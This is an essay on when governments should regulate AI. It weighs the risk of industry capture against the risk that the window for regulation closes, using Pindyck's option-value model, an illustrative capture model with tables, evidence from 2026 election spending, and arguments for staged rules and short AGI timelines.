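Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". A government has reason to wait because it cannot recover what it spends on reducing pollution, but it also has reason to act early because it cannot undo some of the damage that pollution does.

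In his main example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average. In ten years the government will learn whether each ton of pollution does more or less harm than it now expects. Waiting until then is better by $87 million. But if the pollution clears from the environment half as fast, so the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million.

Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by reversing it after ten years. The easier a policy is to reverse, the less a government risks by adopting it early. For AI, the risk of capture is therefore a much stronger reason to wait if legislators could never repeal a captured law.

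Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable in this model, because a government that waits can skip the policy if the damage proves to be nil and still adopt it if the damage is severe. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage without changing the average, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million.

Pindyck's result depends on the government being able to adopt its policy as easily in ten years as today, because the polluters never become strong enough to stop it. This assumption may not hold for AI. Under the closing-window argument, a government that waits to keep its options open may lose the option to regulate, so uncertainty about when that will happen is a reason to act.

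Economists who use such models disagree about which irreversibility is usually larger. Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage, which favours waiting, though he revisits this result for cases with a tipping point. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is worth more when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close.

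### A simple model

The model below adds the possibility that the window closes. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Having no rules counts as zero, and the other quantities are:

- **S**, the value of sound rules
- **K**, the harm done by a captured rule that stays in force
- **r**, the chance that legislators repair a captured rule
- **c**, the chance of capture if they act now
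- **w**, the chance of capture if they act later
- **b**, the chance that the window closes before they act
- **D**, the cost of going without rules during the delay

If legislators repair a captured rule, it is worth as much as a sound one. If they do not, it does harm. Its average value is therefore:

Q = rS − (1 − r)K

The two choices are then worth:

Acting now = (1 − c)S + cQ

Waiting = (1 − b)[(1 − w)S + wQ] − D

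Suppose that S is 100, K is 40 and r is 30 per cent. A captured rule is then worth 30 − 28 = 2 on average. Suppose that waiting would cut the chance of capture from 50 to 30 per cent, and that the delay does no harm. Acting now is worth 50 + 1 = 51. Waiting is worth 70 + 0.6 = 70.6 if the window is certain to stay open, but only 42.4 if there is a 40 per cent chance that it closes. Acting now is better once that chance exceeds about 28 per cent.

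The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Acting now | Waiting, if the window stays open | Acting now is better if the chance of closing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 70.6 | 28% |
| Legislators never repair a captured rule (r = 0) | 30 | 58 | 48% |
| They repair it 60% of the time (r = 0.6) | 72 | 83.2 | 13% |
| An unrepaired captured rule is still worth 60 (K = −60) | 86 | 91.6 | 6% |
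| The delay costs 10 (D = 10) | 51 | 60.6 | 14% |
| A sound or repaired early rule is worth only 80 | 38 | 70.6 | 46% |
| Waiting raises the chance of capture to 60% (w = 0.6) | 51 | 41.2 | 0% |

Weak capture, shown in the fourth row, is a poor reason to wait because even the captured rule is mostly effective. In the sixth row, early rules contain technical mistakes even without capture. In this example, such mistakes favour waiting almost as much as irreparable capture does.

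The chance of repair probably varies by rule. Controls on entry to trucking and airlines lasted for decades, while Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect. A licensing system that protected incumbents might therefore belong in the second row and a reporting duty in the third.

The model may overstate the advantage of acting early, because companies that become strong enough to block new safeguards can probably also stop legislators from repairing a captured rule. If nobody can repair an early rule once the window has closed, the chance of the window closing must exceed about 40 per cent, rather than 28, for acting now to be better than waiting.

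The model also leaves out part of the option value of waiting, because its later legislature passes a rule whether or not the industry has captured it. Legislators who had learned to recognise a captured bill could reject it. If captured rules cannot be repaired, this ability raises the value of waiting from 58 to 70, and acting now is better only if the chance of closing exceeds 57 per cent. With the original numbers the ability adds nothing, because even a captured rule is slightly better than none and legislators would pass it anyway.

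### Does delay lower the risk of capture or raise it?

People who disagree about early AI laws often also disagree about whether rules will be easier or harder for the industry to capture in a few years. The original numbers are based on the assumption that capture will be harder. The next table shows how much harder it must become for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the window closes | Waiting is better only if the later chance of capture is below |
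|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 49% or more | Never better |

One argument for delay is that it lowers the risk of capture. Officials depend most on companies' knowledge while a technology is new. In a few years, governments could have more experts of their own, and more independent auditors could know how to examine a model. Dickinson also describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to video games, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. A company with a draft bill ready is well placed to take advantage of that fear.

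AI companies may also find it harder to agree on what to lobby for if there are more of them. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the number competing to build the most capable models could rise substantially if large initial training runs matter less.

Voters may become harder to ignore too. AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 American midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published days before the vote, reports that these groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to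 a system such as banking or aviation would change the politics very quickly. If he is right, companies that can block a law now might lose that ability by next year.

One argument is that delay raises the risk of capture, because AI companies are becoming richer. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political as well as economic power, and warns that they may use their systems to influence public opinion. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

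Election spending can also frighten legislators who are not its target. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), some super PACs were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. One such lawmaker, Alex Bores, had written an AI bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to The Intercept's figures in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). He lost in June, though he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

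Waiting for information is also less useful if the industry controls what the regulator learns. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (2020), Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov model a company that wants its regulator to delay, such as a drug maker facing a recall. The company chooses which tests to run and when. If its interests are close to the regulator's, it eventually reveals everything, and the regulator gains by waiting. If their interests differ widely, the company reveals just enough each time to prevent action.

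Suppose a regulator believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a product is dangerous and will act if the chance is above 50 per cent. The company runs a test that a safe product always passes and a dangerous one fails only a third of the time. The product has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and a pass lowers the regulator's estimate to exactly 50 per cent, so the regulator waits. The test result is honest, but the regulator is no better off on average than if it had acted without the test. A government that waits for evidence about AI could be in the same position unless it can run or order its own tests.

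Independent experts may not stay independent either. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, said in November that several safety groups privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but would not sign it for fear of losing relationships or funding. He concluded that the company had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". This is a critic's account of private conversations, but it describes how expertise could grow without making capture harder.

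Later rules might also have to cover more companies. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window" in which a few large organisations are far ahead of everyone else and regulators can target those organisations. Once small companies can also build dangerous models, a rule will have to cover them or miss much of the danger. A fixed compliance cost would then protect incumbents more than it does today.

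The midterms do not settle the dispute, because candidates lose for many reasons and the industry's opponents also spent money. But the two cases partly concern different kinds of capture. Expertise helps officials notice a clause that would shut out newcomers, but companies can use money to stop or weaken a bill. Delay could therefore reduce the risk of entry barriers while increasing the risk of corrosive capture.

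The chance of later capture is also linked to the chance that the window closes. If companies gain enough power to block safeguards, they will probably also have more influence over any that pass. Someone who expects the window to close for this reason can't consistently expect late rules to be free of capture, and someone who expects voters to restrain the companies should not expect the companies to close the window. A high chance of closing is consistent with a low chance of later capture mainly if the window closes for technical reasons, such as cheaper training. Barnett considers technical causes much harder to reverse than company influence.

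Delaying regulation may well lead to better rules if the government uses the time to hire experts and obtain its own access to models. If it merely postpones a vote, the companies will probably learn more in the meantime than it does.

### Acting in stages

Legislators could regulate in stages, requiring disclosure now and adding licensing later if the evidence justified it. Pindyck's model gives some support for starting with cheap measures. In one version, the government can choose how much pollution to prevent, and each further ton costs more than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million if the first ton costs $4,000 to prevent, but acting now is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000.

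*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies a similar choice for companies that might adopt AI. By running a small pilot, a company can learn how the technology works in its own business at limited cost and still decide against full adoption. Waiting also keeps the company flexible, but teaches it nothing about itself. The paper cites a warning that a pilot followed by a later decision counts as an option only if the loss is limited and the company has a credible right to make a real decision later. A disclosure law limits the loss because it gives officials no power to refuse a newcomer permission. It is less certain that legislators will be able to make a real decision later.

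The earlier model can show both the benefit and the danger of regulating in stages. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the window closes, acting now is worth 51 and waiting is worth 49.4. Suppose a disclosure law is worth 10 on its own, and what officials learn from it lowers the later chance of capture from 30 to 20 per cent. If the window stays open, the full rules are worth 80.4 on average. If it closes, only the disclosure law remains. The staged approach is then worth 0.7 × 80.4 + 0.3 × 10 = 59.3, more than either acting now or waiting.

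But companies could point to the disclosure law as proof that nothing more is needed. If that raised the chance of closing to 45 per cent, the staged approach would be worth 48.7, less than either alternative.

Legislators could reduce this danger by enacting both stages at once. The law might require disclosure immediately and prior approval from 2029, unless the legislature voted to cancel the second stage. Opponents of licensing would then need a majority to stop it, rather than just having to block a new bill. However, legislators can easily postpone or remove requirements that have not yet taken effect, as they did in the EU and Colorado.

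The second stage could instead begin after a specified event, such as a government test finding that a model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how to pace AI development, notes that each kind of rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. With a start date, companies would know when licensing begins, but dangerous models might arrive first. A test-based trigger would follow the danger more closely, but companies would have a reason to dispute the test.

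Limiting the pace of development is another form of partial action. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. The company is more eager to expand than the public would like, and it may know more than the government. The government caps the technology's scale in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns.

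If the company knows no more than the government, it expands up to the cap, which is where the government would have stopped anyway. If it stays below the cap, it probably has reason to think more information is worth waiting for, and the public, which is less keen to expand, would want at least as much caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however keen it is. Under certain conditions, this is also the only policy with the best worst case that the government would never want to replace partway through.

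The proof assumes that the government always serves the public. A captured regulator could raise the cap whenever the largest company was ready to expand, or set it so that challengers could not catch up. An adjustable cap therefore needs more protection from capture than a fixed reporting duty, because officials would repeatedly have to decide where to set it.

### If there is no time for stages

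Regulating in stages takes years, and some people think governments have only months. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027 and puts his median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at perhaps early 2028. He argues that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a severe slowdown within six to twelve months. On that timeline, a 2029 licensing law informed by an earlier disclosure law would come too late.

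Hashim and colleagues agree that federal legislation within a few months looks unlikely, but they reject giving up on policy and think states are the best hope for fast action. California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the proposals.

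If Jurkovic is right, the window will probably close and delay would do serious harm, so under the model it is better to act now despite the risk of capture. But the model assumes that a legislature can enact sound rules immediately. A full licensing system needs staff, tests and an appeals process, and a legislature that rushed it through in three months would probably rely heavily on the companies' drafts. An emergency power is quicker to write, though it gives officials wide discretion. Legislators could limit the power to a short list of dangers, make each order expire after 60 days unless a court extended it, and require disclosure in the same law. The two stages would then run at the same time. Jurkovic also wants outside groups to start measuring AI progress and how companies divide their computing power, so that a pause would be practical.

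AI forecasts differ too much for a government to plan around one date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts two of them. One is that AI will resemble a new country of highly intelligent people by 2030 at the latest. The other is from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

A legislator who is unsure whether timelines are short can use a weighted average. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they are short. If they are, the window has an 80 per cent chance of closing before the next opportunity to act, and if they aren't, it has a 10 per cent chance. The weighted average is 27.5 per cent, which is very close to the point at which acting now becomes better with the original numbers. So a legislator who thinks short timelines are unlikely may still have good reason to act on that possibility.

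Jack Clark of Anthropic expected powerful AI within a few years but worried about backing policies that would help only if he was right. In *Import AI 405* (2025), Clark wrote that he had so far supported measures that would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. A duty to report dangerous capabilities and serious incidents meets that standard, because officials could use the reports to justify an emergency order next year or to write better licensing rules in ten years.
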